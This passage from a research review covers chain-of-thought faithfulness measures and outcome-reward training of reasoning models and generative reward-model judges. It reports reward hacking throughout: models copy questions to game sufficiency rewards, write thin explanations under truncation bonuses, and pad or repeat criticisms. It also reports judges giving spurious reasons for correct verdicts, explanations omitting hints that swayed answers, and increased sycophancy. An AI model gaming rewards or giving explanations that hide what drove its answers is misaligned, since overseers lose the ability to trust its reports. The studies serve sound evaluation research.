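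To find out whether the explanations helped, Yu and colleagues repeated the training with a prompt that told the model to answer directly. Zhu and colleagues' study of human choices lacked this comparison. On tasks where both measures had ended below 0.15, the models that explained were 5.3 points less accurate on average than the models that didn't. On the other tasks, they were 18 points more accurate. The measures therefore identified quite well the tasks on which explaining improved accuracy.

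The results also varied with model size. The 1.5-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5 ended with low scores on both measures for most tasks. The 7-billion-parameter version wrote sufficient explanations on more tasks, but on some of them the causal importance of its explanations was still close to zero. A more capable model can write a clearer explanation and also need it less.

### Difficult tasks make explanations matter

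Lanham and colleagues had already found large differences between tasks. They tested a 175-billion-parameter assistant on eight sets of multiple-choice questions. Writing an explanation changed its answer less than 10% of the time on three sets of school-level science questions, but more than 60% of the time on algebra word problems. On seven of the eight sets, explaining changed a 13-billion-parameter model's answers more often than the larger model's. They also tested models on addition problems, whose difficulty they could set exactly, and found that models relied less on explanations for easier sums.

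Jia and Mu (2026), in *From Decorative to Load-Bearing*, studied this more systematically by inserting errors. They took questions that a model had answered correctly, changed one step of its explanation, deleted everything after that step and made the model continue. For example, they might change a 2 to a 7, or add a confident statement that a wrong option was correct. If the model still reached the right answer, the altered step had not determined it. The table shows how often the error led to a wrong answer:

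| Questions | Gemma-2-9B's normal accuracy | Gemma-2-9B | Llama-3.1-8B | DeepSeek-R1-Distill-7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| School mathematics | 86.5% | 3.9% | 12.4% | 5.1% |
| General knowledge | 74.8% | 22.3% | 62.8% | 2.7% |
| Hard reasoning puzzles | 57.9% | 40.9% | 65.5% | 16.8% |

Gemma and Llama relied more on explanations when questions were harder. The errors inserted into the explanations had differed between questions, so Jia and Mu also tested the same types of error across tasks. Changing numbers misled Gemma 3.9% of the time in school mathematics but 64.5% in difficult multi-step arithmetic. Across 28,584 altered explanations, difficulty accounted for 98.8% of the variation explained by their statistical model, and the type of error for 0.8%.

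Some of the errors on the hard puzzles were scoring mistakes. When two people checked a random sample, they put the rate at 24% instead of 44%. The order of the three groups stayed the same, with 15% for general knowledge and 0% for school mathematics. The best evidence comes from comparing categories of general-knowledge questions, which all had four options. The rate ranged from 7.5% in high-school psychology to 53.7% in a category of facts about the world.

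Difficulty here means difficulty for a particular model. Jia and Mu measured it by the model's own accuracy, and Llama, which was less accurate than Gemma, followed the errors more often on the same tasks. This fits Yu and colleagues' results. If training teaches a model to fill in a small sudoku grid directly, the model no longer needs the explanation, even though the puzzle may look as though it needs careful deduction.

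The last column of the table, for DeepSeek-R1-Distill-7B, is harder to interpret. This model learned its style of reasoning from a much larger model and often questions its own steps. It may have resisted the errors because it noticed them, which would mean it was using the explanation carefully, or because it ignored the explanation. Jia and Mu had a language model sort the cases into "ignored" and "corrected", but the result depended heavily on the instructions it was given. For the same Gemma outputs, the share labelled "ignored" ranged from 4.0% to 89.2%.

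### What truncation tests cannot show

A truncation test measures whether the answer depends on the text after the cut, but not why. The explanation's reasons might lead the model to the answer, or the model might copy the answer from the explanation's last line. Yu and colleagues remove the stated answer when they measure sufficiency, but not when they measure causal importance. In a separate study, *CRoS* (2026), Yu, Chen and colleagues showed how much a stated answer can distort the result. They took a sentence that gave away the answer, inserted it at different places in an explanation, and left every other sentence unchanged. The score on Lanham and colleagues' truncation test ranged from 0.25 to 0.68, depending on where the sentence was inserted.

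The extra text might also help simply by giving the model more computation before it answers, or by carrying information in its phrasing that a human reader would miss. Lanham and colleagues tested both possibilities and found that replacing explanations with rows of dots gave no gain in accuracy, and that paraphrasing them left accuracy almost unchanged. For that model at least, the explanations seem to have helped through the ordinary meaning of their words.

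Interrupting a model can change its answer, because it has had little training in answering halfway through an explanation. In the smaller models Boppana and colleagues tested, the probe increasingly outperformed the forced early answers as the explanation went on. The models apparently contained information about the answer that their forced answers didn't reflect. A truncation test would then overstate how much the rest of the explanation mattered.

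Removing an explanation also tests something different from contradicting it. When Cox and colleagues replaced explanations with an ellipsis, the answer changed at most 20% of the time in 18 of 20 combinations of model and task. But on questions about anachronisms, every model changed its answer more than half the time when they replaced its explanation with a misleading one. The models didn't need an explanation to answer these questions but often followed a misleading one, so a low score on a truncation test doesn't mean that a model would ignore an error in its explanation.

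A high score also doesn't mean that the reasoning is sound. Yu and colleagues include an explanation from their mathematics training, where both measures rose. The problem asks for the area between two V-shaped lines. The region is a square, but the model described it as a triangle with the wrong corners, multiplied half of 6 by 1.5 and got 4.5, which happens to be the correct area.

In *Faithfulness as Information Flow*, Jia, Benton and Easley (2026) compared two models on questions where a hint in the prompt had changed the answer. Judges found that Qwen3-8B acknowledged the hint in 89.4% of its explanations and DeepSeek-R1-Distill-14B in 54.3%. But hiding the explanation changed the answer probabilities less for Qwen3-8B, so a measure based on removal ranked the two models in the opposite order. Jia, Benton and Easley conclude that this measure is unreliable. It may instead have measured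 a different property, since a model can depend heavily on an explanation that leaves out the hint.

Some evidence also supports truncation. In *A Causal Lens for Evaluating Faithfulness Metrics*, Zaman and Srivastava (2025) edited models to create pairs of explanations in which they knew which one was faithful, then checked how often each measure scored the faithful one higher. According to *CASE* (2026), which uses truncation because of this work, truncation and replacement with filler text were among the most reliable measures. Both seem reasonable for detecting explanations that a model ignores, but a high score doesn't prove that the explanation is correct.

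### Teaching a model to use its explanations

Yu and colleagues suspected that on some tasks the model didn't use its explanations because it almost never wrote a useful one. They chose eight tasks with scores near zero and had a stronger model, o3-mini, write step-by-step explanations as if teaching a student. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-3B on these explanations without the final answers, then trained it with the outcome reward as before. The scores at the end of training were approximately:

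| Expert explanations | Causal importance | Sufficiency |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.05 | Below 0.1 |
| 2 or 8 | 0.18 to 0.28 | 0.45 to 0.5 |
| 64 | 0.4 | 0.65 |
| 512 | 0.4 | 0.75 |

Even two examples helped, and 64 gave most of the benefit. Accuracy also rose, from about 30% without expert explanations to 50–63% with the larger sets. After this training, when the model had to rotate or crop a grid of numbers, it wrote out each intermediate grid instead of just listing the operations as before. The expert explanations also taught it methods for solving the puzzles, so greater reliance on its own explanations doesn't account for all of the gain in accuracy.

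The other remedy needs no expert. Yu and colleagues added one of the two measures to the reward:

reward = outcome reward + α · SR, or

reward = outcome reward + β · CIR

Setting α or β to 1 worked best. Training on either measure generally also raised the other, and final accuracy was about the same as with the outcome reward alone. On tasks where the model initially got almost no answers right, the extra reward didn't reliably improve accuracy, because it contains no information about how to solve the puzzle.

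A model can easily exploit a reward for sufficiency by copying the question into its explanation. The verifier then gets the question both times, so its two answers will tend to agree even if the explanation adds nothing. Yu and colleagues therefore rescored the explanations with a stricter measure that also deletes any paraphrase of the question. The scores still improved over training, so copying can't account for all of the gain.

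Another weakness of the formula is that it adds the bonus to wrong answers too. With α set to 1, a wrong answer with a sufficient explanation earns as much as a correct answer with an insufficient one. Some of the explanations in Yu and colleagues' paper look detailed but make no sense. In one, a model trained on causal importance had to find the fewest swaps that would make a string of 0s and 1s alternate. It filled two lists with about 20 apparently arbitrary numbers each and answered 557.

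*CRoS* raises a more serious objection to rewarding causal importance through truncation. A model can make its answer sensitive to truncation by reasoning well, but also by writing a thin explanation and being less confident in its answer throughout. Yu, Chen and colleagues trained Gemma-3-4B with different rewards on two kinds of puzzle and found signs that the model was doing the latter. Explanations averaged 316 tokens with a causal importance bonus, compared with 1,890 with the outcome reward alone, and the share of informative steps was 31% rather than 52%.

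Their alternative keeps all the steps but scrambles their order. If later steps build on earlier ones, scrambling should make the answer less likely. The score for an explanation is

F = ℓ(original order) − average ℓ(scrambled order)

where ℓ is the average log-probability of the answer's tokens. Suppose the answer is a single token with a probability of 80% after the original explanation, and 40% and 20% after two scrambled versions. The natural logarithms are −0.22, −0.92 and −1.61, so F is −0.22 + 1.26, or 1.04. The method, also called CRoS, then ranks the correct outputs in each group by F and gives a bonus to the highest and a penalty to the lowest. Wrong answers get neither, which avoids the problem with Yu and colleagues' formula.

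| Reward | Accuracy on the two trained puzzles | Accuracy on five new puzzles |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 2.0% | 37.0% |
| Outcome reward only | 34.5% | 41.8% |
| With causal importance (truncation) | 32.5% | 34.2% |
| With sufficiency | 31.0% | 43.8% |
| With CRoS | 34.5% | 46.8% |

These results help reconcile the two studies. The causal importance bonus lowered accuracy only slightly on the puzzles used in training, which is where Yu and colleagues measured it, but on new puzzles it left the model worse than before training. CRoS did best on the new puzzles. Its three-point lead over the sufficiency bonus could easily be chance with 500 test problems, but it also came first at the other four difficulty settings. Its advantage also held in a model with 12 billion parameters.

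One limitation of CRoS is that it calculates F with a frozen copy of the model from before training. It therefore rewards explanations whose order would affect the original model's predictions, but the trained model may use them differently. CRoS also assumes that order matters. That makes sense for a calculation, but an explanation of why people like a gamble may consist of separate considerations, such as a high average payoff and a small usual loss. A model could rely on both and predict just as well if their order were swapped.

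Making a model rely more on its explanations can also do harm. CRoS produced the highest rate of sycophancy, here meaning going along with hints in the prompt, at 0.218 compared with 0.139 for the outcome reward alone. On a set of impossible questions, the model declined to answer 4.0% of the time, down from 7.6%. Yu, Chen and colleagues suggest that once an answer appears in the explanation, a model that relies on its explanations tends to repeat it in the final response, even when it should have declined.

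Jia, Benton and Easley change the update but not the reward, which avoids giving the model a score to exploit. Early explain-first systems hid the question from the part that made the prediction. One of their methods does something similar, but only while the software calculates the update, so training can't directly strengthen the path from question to answer. The model still sees the question when it writes. In another version, only the explanation's tokens directly shape the update. Qwen2.5-7B, trained on mathematics with that version, matched the accuracy of ordinary GRPO, and its answers became more sensitive to the explanation and less sensitive to the question. However, it followed wrong hints about as often as the model trained with ordinary GRPO.

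## Do models trained on correct verdicts give the right reasons?

Cutting an explanation short can show whether a model uses it, but not whether the reasons in it are good. Researchers often judge a model's reasons by comparing them with the reasons people gave for the same decision. In 2026, several teams did this for generative reward models, which explain a choice between two texts before making it.

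### Models that judge other models

Developers often train language models on tasks that no program can score, such as consoling a friend. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, they collect human preferences between pairs of responses, train a reward model to predict those preferences, and use its predictions as the reward for another model. Older reward models output a single number for each response. A generative reward model writes a critique of both responses and then chooses one, but developers commonly reward it only for choosing the response that people preferred.

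These judges use explain-then-predict on a large scale, and some learn from more than 100,000 human choices. They are also a hard test of the method, because a blind guess is right half the time and many correct choices can therefore follow unsound reasons, as in the earlier calculation for two-option answers. *Judging the Justification* (Sun, Bai and colleagues, 2026) shows formally that the average reward equals the probability of choosing correctly, whatever the critiques contain. A judge that is right 75% of the time because it checks facts gets the same average reward as one that is right equally often because it prefers longer responses.

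But the two judges would affect a model trained on their verdicts very differently, because the one that prefers length would reward padding and the model would learn to pad. *R-Align* (Lai, Huang and colleagues, 2026) compared two judges that agreed with human choices about equally often, 74.7% and 74.1% of the time on one benchmark. Each judge then supplied the reward for training the same 8-billion-parameter model. The reward rose steadily in both runs, but on outside tests the model got better with one judge and much worse with the other. The judge that made the model worse had given unsound reasons for 59.0% of its correct choices, compared with 40.0% for the other.

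### Correct choices with flawed critiques

*Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (Zongqi Wang, Rui Wang and colleagues, 2026) measured how often judge models choose correctly but give flawed critiques. It used HelpSteer3, a dataset in which people compared two responses and explained their preferences. Gemini 2.5 Pro compared each judge's criticisms with the human ones. Critiques were flawed in 44% of the correct choices made by an open 7-billion-parameter judge, 34% of those by Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 26% of those by Gemini 2.5 Pro itself.

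In one example, two responses describe the causes of the French Revolution. The judge correctly picked the first because it listed several connected causes, but it also described both as factually correct. The human reviewer had rejected the second for its historical errors, such as blaming the revolution mainly on the weakness of Louis XVI.

On 500 mathematics problems, by contrast, models almost never reached the correct answer through an invalid solution. Zongqi Wang and colleagues attribute the difference to the number of possible answers. This is probably part of it, but the standards also differed. A mathematical solution is valid or invalid, whereas a critique could count as flawed for missing the reviewer's main points, even if everything in it was true. The figures also don't isolate the effect of an outcome reward, because Claude and Gemini are general-purpose models without specific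 training as judges.

The researchers checked their measure on 49 critiques that they had labelled by hand. GPT-5 mini agreed with the labels 49% of the time when it only had to decide whether a critique was correct, and 86% of the time when it compared the critique's main points with the human reviewer's. The improvement is large, although with so few critiques the true value of the second figure could plausibly be anywhere from 73% to 93%. Language models apparently have trouble noticing what a plausible critique omits unless they also have a person's reasons.

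### Counting the reasons people gave

Another team at Alibaba gave each critique a score instead of a pass or fail. Binghai Wang, Yantao Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Outcome Accuracy is Not Enough*, call their measure rationale consistency. They took 1,000 comparisons from HelpSteer3 and had GPT-5 break the reviewers' comments into separate, specific reasons, about four per comparison. The judge had to list five reasons before choosing. A second language model then matched the two lists and gave each match a score from 0 to 1. For one comparison,

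rationale consistency = S / n

where n is the number of human reasons and S is the highest total score that any matching can achieve. Each of the judge's reasons can match only one human reason, so a vague remark that covers everything gets credit only once. The overall score is the average across comparisons.

For example, one user asked for advertisements for something called "Tips", built around playing a game in advance to relieve stress, with a "count limit 100". The reviewers preferred response B and gave four reasons:

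- Response A left out the name "Tips".
- Response A used hashtags, which don't suit advertisements.
- Response A's advertisements were longer than 100 characters.
- Response B left out the idea of playing in advance.

OpenAI's reasoning models o3 and the smaller o3-mini both chose B. The reasons o3-mini gave included B's heading, which specified fewer than 100 characters, its appealing emoji and its clearly labelled options. None of these matched a human reason, so o3-mini scored 0. The o3 model identified the missing name, the excess length and B's own omission, and scored 3/4.

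Across the 1,000 comparisons, o3-mini chose correctly about as often as o3, but its rationale consistency was almost 50% lower. Even the best of the 19 models tested scored only about 0.4 on this measure. Two different matching models gave almost identical scores.

Binghai Wang and colleagues call correct verdicts for wrong reasons "deceptive alignment". The term usually refers to a model that has goals of its own and behaves well during training so that its developers won't change those goals. Nothing in the study suggests that o3-mini was hiding anything. A judge can choose a response because it has emoji and be right by coincidence.

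### Reasons before and after training

Comparing different models can't show what an outcome reward does, because the models differ in many other ways. Binghai Wang and colleagues therefore trained judges from the same starting model with GRPO, using either a reward for the correct choice alone or a reward that also depended on the reasons. They measured rationale consistency on HelpSteer3 and on a separate set of creative writing that other people had reviewed. They also had DeepSeek-R1 label common flaws, such as praising one response without comparing it with the other:

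| Training | Consistency, HelpSteer3 | Consistency, creative writing | One-sided praise |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 25.1% | 23.9% | 17.8% |
| Choice only | 21.1% | 16.8% | 62.0% |
| Choice and reasons | 37.2% | 25.3% | 0.05% |

Training on the choice alone made the reasons less like the human ones on both sets, even though the two trained judges earned almost the same reward for their choices throughout training. Before training, most reasons cited specific evidence, such as the location of an error. After training on the choice alone, more of them were general remarks, such as that a response was more detailed or that some code had a logical error. Binghai Wang and colleagues think the model stopped checking carefully because it could earn nearly as much reward by relying on superficial cues, which is what we would expect when training rewards only the choice.

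They also suspect that the judge often picked a winner first and then praised it. The rise in one-sided praise fits this, but they didn't test whether the choice depended on the critique.

Lai and colleagues, at the company StepFun, ran a similar experiment. They counted a correct choice as spurious if the judge's reasons missed the decisive points in a reference explanation. The table shows the share of correct choices that were spurious for a 14-billion-parameter judge on three collections of comparisons:

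| Training | HelpSteer3 | RewardBench 2 | PPE-Preference |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 40.0% | 20.1% | 36.9% |
| Choice only | 46.9% | 29.0% | 45.7% |
| Choice and reasons | 29.2% | 14.6% | 26.9% |

On HelpSteer3, training on the choice alone raised the judge's accuracy from 74.1% to 75.5%, but the share of all comparisons it got right for the right reasons fell from 44.5% to 40.1%. The spurious share of an 8-billion-parameter judge barely changed, falling from 45.8% to 44.6% on HelpSteer3 and rising by one or two points on the other two collections. These results suggest that an outcome reward doesn't reliably improve a judge's reasons and sometimes makes them worse.

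The percentages depend heavily on the standard used to judge the reasons. Lai and colleagues used Gemini 3 Pro to check whether each judge's reasons matched reference explanations, which were partly summarized from human reviews and partly written by Gemini 3 Pro itself. By this measure, 12.4% of Gemini 2.5 Pro's correct choices on HelpSteer3 had unsound reasons, less than half the figure that Zongqi Wang and colleagues reported for the same model. The changes during training are more informative than the percentages themselves, because the standard was the same before and after.

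### Rewarding the verdict and the reasons together

All three teams found that adding the reasons to the reward helped, but they combined the two in different ways. Binghai Wang and colleagues multiply them:

reward = R_reasons × R_choice

R_choice is 1 for a correct choice and 0 otherwise. R_reasons is average precision, a standard measure that is higher when the matching reasons come early in the judge's list. Each position with a match contributes the share of the judge's reasons up to that point that match a human one, and R_reasons is the sum of these shares divided by the number of human reasons. If the reviewers gave four reasons and the judge's first and third reasons match two of them, the reward for a correct choice is (1/1 + 2/3) / 4, or about 0.42. If the matches came fourth and fifth, it would be (1/4 + 2/5) / 4, or about 0.16.

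Under this formula, a correct choice with none of the human reasons earns nothing, just like a wrong choice. Zongqi Wang and colleagues always give a correct choice a reward of 1, plus a bonus if the critique is similar enough to the human one. Lai and colleagues give a reward of 1 if the choice and the reasons both pass, and 0 otherwise.

Unlike an outcome reward alone, all three can teach the model something when every output in a group makes the correct choice, for example when one critique finds a factual error and another praises the formatting.

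The judges' choices improved as well. Binghai Wang and colleagues tested theirs on RM-Bench, which includes subtle differences and misleading style, and JudgeBench, which has hard questions of knowledge and reasoning:

| Starting model | Reward | RM-Bench | JudgeBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B | Choice only | 83.6% | 70.0% |
| Qwen3-14B | Choice and reasons | 86.7% | 79.1% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | Choice only | 84.9% | 75.7% |
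| Qwen3-30B-A3B | Choice and reasons | 87.1% | 82.0% |

Zongqi Wang and colleagues reported a smaller gain. Their 7-billion-parameter judge averaged 61.6% on seven benchmarks without the bonus for reasons. They report an average of 64.8% with the bonus, but the seven scores they list average 63.4%. The judge's language changed more clearly than its scores. With the bonus, its critiques used 4,436 different adjectives and verbs, compared with 1,633 for a judge trained on the choice alone. Words such as "incorrect" and "unusable" became more common, and "comprehensive" and "clear" became rarer.

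These gains don't prove that better reasoning caused the better choices. A list of human reasons contains far more information than a single preference, so a judge trained on both had more to learn from. A fairer comparison would give the judge trained without reasons some other extra information, such as many more human preferences.

The critiques do seem to have become more useful to other models. Gemini 2.5 Pro revised computer programs using only the judges' critiques. With critiques from Zongqi Wang and colleagues' judge, 87.2% of the revised programs passed their tests, compared with 82.3% with critiques from the judge trained on the choice alone. The judge trained with the bonus had selected the programs to be revised in both cases, so better selection can't explain the difference. The experiment didn't test whether such critiques help human readers.

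Both Alibaba teams found that the reward still has to depend on whether the choice is correct. When Binghai Wang and colleagues rewarded only the reasons, the judge's verdicts stopped matching its critiques. When Zongqi Wang and colleagues also gave the bonus to wrong choices, average accuracy fell to 62.8%, and the critiques stopped improving later in training.

Models can also exploit a reward for matching human reasons. Zongqi Wang and colleagues first scored a judge's critiques by how many of the human points they included, and the judge learned to write far too many criticisms. They switched to F1, which also penalizes points that don't match. Late in a long training run, the judge then began to repeat the same criticism, so they had to instruct the scoring model to check for repetition.

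Human explanations are also expensive, and most preference datasets don't include them. Zongqi Wang and colleagues tried using the bonus only where human critiques existed and the plain outcome reward elsewhere, but this did worse than using the outcome reward for everything. They got better results by training another model to predict the bonus and updating it continually as the judge's critiques changed. On their own benchmarks, this worked about as well as having human critiques for all the data.

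### Human ratings in relation extraction

In all these studies of judges, language models did most of the scoring. Guo, Shi and colleagues (2025) instead had people rate the explanations in *The Answer Lies Within*, which used a task called relation extraction. The model reads two sentences, such as "Gadahn is also known as Azzam al-Amriki" and "Arcandor was known as Karstadt in 2000", and decides whether they express the same relation. In this dataset they don't, because the first gives another name for a person and the second gives one for a company. Language models often answer "yes" because both sentences contain "known as".

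The researchers' method, CogRE, has the model summarize the relation in each sentence, pick out the phrases that express it, reason about whether the two relations match, and answer yes or no. They trained two models of about 14 billion parameters, Phi-4 and Qwen2.5-14B, with GRPO. One version of the reward depended only on the answer. The other added a bonus for using relevant phrases in the explanation, but only when the answer was correct.

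The researchers collected explanations in which the untrained model had correctly answered "yes", and used a language model to extract the phrases that expressed each relation. For the relation between a place and a larger place that contains it, these included "located" and "capital". They also added words from the dataset's name for each relation, so no person had to write the phrases. The bonus is a weighted count of these phrases divided by the length of the explanation, so it favours short explanations.

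Two people with a background in language processing rated 40 explanations for each combination of model, dataset and training. An explanation could earn one point for each correct and concise summary and one for a reasonable account of whether the relations matched. The highest possible total in each cell is therefore 120:

| Model and dataset | Before training | Accuracy reward | Accuracy and phrase reward |
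|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-4, TACRED | 89 | 93 | 111 |
| Phi-4, NYT29 | 69 | 87 | 99 |
| Qwen2.5-14B, TACRED | 85 | 87 | 104 |
| Qwen2.5-14B, NYT29 | 59 | 58 | 91 |
| All four (out of 480) | 302 | 325 | 405 |

The accuracy reward alone raised the total by 23 points, or about 8%, and 18 of those points came from Phi-4 on NYT29. In that case the model's F1 score, which balances missed relations against false alarms, also rose from 17.3% to 41.0%. In the other three cases F1 rose by only three or four points, and the ratings changed by +4, +2 and −1. This resembles Yu and colleagues' finding that causal importance and sufficiency rose reliably only where accuracy improved a great deal, though four cases are too few to establish a pattern. The one-point drop is weak evidence about the reward's effect, because Qwen2.5-14B hardly changed during that training run.

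The phrase reward added another 80 points. Guo and colleagues highlight a 54% improvement, from 59 to 91, which is the largest of the four gains and compares the final model with the untrained one. Across all four cases, the ratings rose by 34%.

Some of that rise probably came from the way the test was designed. The raters gave credit for concise summaries and for drawing the same distinctions between relations as the dataset, and the bonus encouraged short explanations that used the dataset's own terms. The raters read equal numbers of explanations for correct and incorrect answers. After training with the phrase reward, the explanations for incorrect answers still received 198 of a possible 240 points, so a high rating did not guarantee that the answer was right.

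### Are human reasons the right standard?

The main objection to these measures is that a model may have good reasons that people didn't list. In the example about advertisements, the user asked for a "count limit 100" without specifying characters or words, and the reviewers assumed characters. If the user meant words, response A was within the limit, and a judge would be right not to mention its length.

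The way Binghai Wang and colleagues built their lists makes omissions more likely. They told GPT-5 to keep only criticisms, and to remove neutral remarks and points on which reviewers contradicted each other. A judge that preferred a response because the response identified the right person would get no credit for that reason, even if a reviewer had given the same one. Praise could never match anything on the list, which may also help explain why one-sided praise almost disappeared when the reward included reasons.

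People also reach the same decision for different reasons. In an example from *In the Eye of the Beholder* (2026), an annotator judged that a statement contradicted a scene, once from a written description and once from a picture. The annotator's explanation from the description was that a girl was playing instead of learning a new program, but from the picture it was that her parents weren't there. *Fine-Grained Perspectives* (2026), a study of a few annotators, concludes that "identical labels do not imply identical reasoning processes". *Agree, Disagree, Explain* (2025) reports that individual annotators also favour certain kinds of reasons. A model that learns to match one group's reasons may partly be learning that group's habits.

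The results on creative writing give this worry some support. Rewarding reasons raised rationale consistency by 12 points on HelpSteer3, the source of the training data, but by only 1.4 points on creative writing that different people had reviewed. Much of the improvement may have been specific to HelpSteer3's reviewers or topics. Zongqi Wang and colleagues also warn that HelpSteer3's critiques may not suit groups with different preferences, such as people in other cultures.

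Lai and colleagues acknowledge that different reasoning can justify the same choice, but think this matters little in practice. They note that strong models such as GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro rarely failed their test, which suggests that capable judges tend to agree on the decisive reasons. But another Gemini model prepared the references and did the grading, so the agreement may partly reflect similarities among language models.

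A more modest defence is that human reasons can be useful without being the final authority. Bailleux, Mukherjee and colleagues (2026), in *Explanation Quality Assessment as Ranking with Listwise Rewards*, use human explanations as their highest standard, but regard people as the right audience for explanations, not as an objective source of truth. An incomplete list of reasons also matters less for comparisons over time. If training on the choice alone had only swapped listed reasons for equally good unlisted ones, one-sided praise would not have risen from 17.8% to 62.0%. DeepSeek-R1 identified the one-sided praise without using the human lists.

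Sun and colleagues use no human reasons. Their method, DeCert, gives each explanation three scores. Soundness measures whether the evidence supports the explanation's claims and whether each conclusion follows from earlier ones. Coverage measures whether the explanation addresses the important differences between the responses. A language model lists these differences without seeing the explanation. Decision support measures whether the established claims are enough to justify the choice.

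The calculation for decision support counts any criterion the explanation leaves out as a win for the rejected response. For programming questions, correctness has a weight of 0.40, following instructions 0.25, completeness 0.20 and clarity 0.15. If the judge chooses response A and establishes only that A is more correct, B is credited with the other three criteria, which gives 0.40 − 0.60 = −0.20. On a scale from 0 to 1, this becomes (1 − 0.20) / 2 = 0.40. If the judge also establishes that A follows the instructions better, the result is 0.65 − 0.35 = 0.30, and the score rises to 0.65.

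The final quality score is the cube root of the three scores multiplied together, so a high score on one can't fully make up for a low score on another. Sun and colleagues sampled several judgments for each comparison and trained the model to prefer correct choices to incorrect ones. When all the choices were correct, they trained it to prefer the best explanation to the worst.

Although this training used no human reasons, agreement with the human lists rose from 0.206 to 0.262. Without the pairs in which every choice was correct, agreement reached only 0.221. Checking evidence and logic therefore led the model to give more of the reasons people had given, which suggests that those reasons reflect more than the reviewers' habits. But language models did the checking, and they may have learned from people which differences count as important.

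Sun and colleagues then edited one of the responses to change an important fact. A judge based on Llama-3.1-8B updated its assessment of that fact 64.5% of the time before training and 88.9% of the time after. Training also made the judge less dependent on the order of the responses, and the share of comparisons it judged correctly in both orders rose from 45.2% to 60.0%. These tests show that its critiques follow the evidence more closely after training. The judge could still choose in some other way and then describe the evidence accurately, and Sun and colleagues acknowledge that they haven't ruled this out.

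## How can accuracy rise while the explanation explains little?

Training on correct choices alone made some judges' reasons worse even as their choices improved. There are at least four ways a model can become more accurate without explaining itself better. Its explanation may give away the answer without supporting it, or give the model room to compute regardless of what the words mean. The explanation may also become too garbled to read, or leave out what influenced the answer. A reward based only on whether the prediction is correct discourages none of these, and each needs a different test.

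### Giving away the answer

Suppose a model writes "About 70% of people will take option B" as its whole explanation and then predicts 70. The explanation has causal importance, because a different number in the text would probably lead to a different prediction. But it gives no reason for people to take B. Researchers call it leakage when an explanation reveals the answer, so that a reader can predict the answer without learning anything about why it holds.

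An outcome reward can reinforce leakage. If the model is already likely to predict 70, stating that number early makes it more likely to give 70 as its final answer. When 70 is a good prediction, the reward reinforces the early statement even if nothing supports it.

Leakage was a problem before researchers used outcome rewards in this way. In *Leakage-Adjusted Simulatability*, Hase, Zhang and colleagues (2020) studied whether explanations help an observer predict a model's answer. They trained a second model, the simulator, to make that prediction. The simulator would be perfectly accurate if every explanation repeated the answer, and it may also be able to guess the answer from the question, so its accuracy alone is a poor measure of the explanations.

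Their measure corrects for both problems. Let C be 1 if the simulator predicts the model's answer correctly and 0 if it doesn't, with the information it receives in brackets. The effect of an explanation z for a question x is

effect = C(x, z) − C(x)

An explanation counts as leaking if the simulator can predict the answer from z alone. The final score, called LAS, gives leaking and non-leaking explanations equal weight:

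LAS = (average effect when leaking + average effect when not leaking) / 2

For example, suppose a model writes 100 explanations and 90 of them leak:

| Explanations | Simulator correct with question only | Simulator correct with question and explanation | Average effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90 leaking | 72 (80%) | 90 (100%) | +20 points |
| 10 not leaking | 6 (60%) | 4 (40%) | −20 points |

The explanations raise the simulator's overall accuracy from 78% to 94%, but those that don't give away the answer lower its accuracy, and LAS is zero.

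Something similar happened with real explanations. Hase and colleagues fine-tuned versions of T5 on human explanations for multiple-choice commonsense questions:

| Source of the explanations | Simulator accuracy | LAS |
|---|---|---|
| People | 90.1% | +14.7 |
| Model that explains, then answers | 82.2% | +3.8 |
| Model that answers, then explains | 92.3% | −1.3 |
| Model that explains every option, then chooses | 88.5% | +10.3 |

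The simulator was most accurate when it used explanations from the model that answered first, but the LAS of those explanations was indistinguishable from zero. Human explanations were much more informative by this measure.

A good explanation can leak, because a complete argument should let a reader work out its conclusion. LAS classes both such an argument and a bare statement of the answer as leaking. Hase and colleagues estimate that about 85% of the human explanations for these questions leaked, and about 97% of those in e-SNLI. The equal weighting can also make the score unreliable when one group is very small.

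Human ratings don't solve the problem. When crowd workers rated the explanations, the best predictor of a high rating was whether the explanation gave away the answer. LAS didn't correlate well with the ratings.

A more direct test is to remove the stated answer and see whether the remaining text still leads to it, as Yu and colleagues did when they measured sufficiency. In *Measuring Weak-to-Strong Legibility of Reasoning Models*, Roytburg, Sridhar and Ippolito (2026) gave weaker models partial explanations from 12 reasoning models and measured how often they reached the correct answer. They then repeated the calculation using only the text before the correct answer first appeared. The two rankings of the 12 models had an average correlation of 0.84, so stated answers don't account for most of the differences between models. However, searching for the answer can miss hints such as "well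 over two thirds", which nearly reveals an answer of 70 without containing the number.

### Making room to compute

A language model performs roughly the same amount of computation for each token, so writing more text before the answer gives it more computation. It can also store intermediate results in its activations and use them later. In principle, a model could benefit from both even if the text had nothing to do with the problem.

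In *Beyond Semantics*, Valmeekam, Palod and colleagues (2025) tested whether the words have to be relevant. They trained small models (about 380 million parameters) to find a path through mazes on a 30-by-30 grid. The models started with random parameters and a vocabulary of 944 tokens, so they had no prior knowledge of language. Before giving the path, a model wrote a record of a search by A\*, a standard algorithm that explores promising squares first. A program could check every step of this record, which is impossible for most explanations in ordinary language.

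For one version of the training data, the researchers paired each maze with the search record from a different maze. The paths were still correct, but the records had no connection to the problem. The table shows how often the models found a valid path:

| Training mazes | Text before the path | New mazes of the same kind | Cave-like mazes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without loops | None | 10.0% | 0.1% |
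| Without loops | Correct record | 79.9% | 0.0% |
| Without loops | Another maze's record | 83.3% | 11.7% |
| Random walls | Correct record | 56.2% | 62.1% |
| Random walls | Another maze's record | 89.1% | 95.4% |

The models trained on irrelevant records never wrote a valid record for the maze they were given, yet on both kinds of maze in the table they did at least as well as the models trained on correct records. For models trained on mazes without loops, training with either type of record gave far better results on new loop-free mazes than training with none, but correct records did not help on the cave-like mazes.

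Valmeekam and colleagues then trained the models further with GRPO, which rewarded them for correct paths. For the random-wall model that had learned from correct records, accuracy on new mazes of the same kind rose from 56.2% to 89.1%. But the share of its correct paths that followed a valid record fell from 81.1% to 43.4%. The model therefore solved about 46% of all mazes with a valid record before this training and about 39% after it.

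This didn't happen to the model trained on mazes without loops. Its accuracy rose from 79.9% to 89.6%, and the valid share also rose slightly, from 97.1% to 98.2%. A maze without loops has only one direct route between two squares, whereas a random-wall maze can have many. Mistakes in the record may therefore have done less harm in the random-wall mazes, which would have weakened the pressure to avoid them, but the experiment didn't test this.

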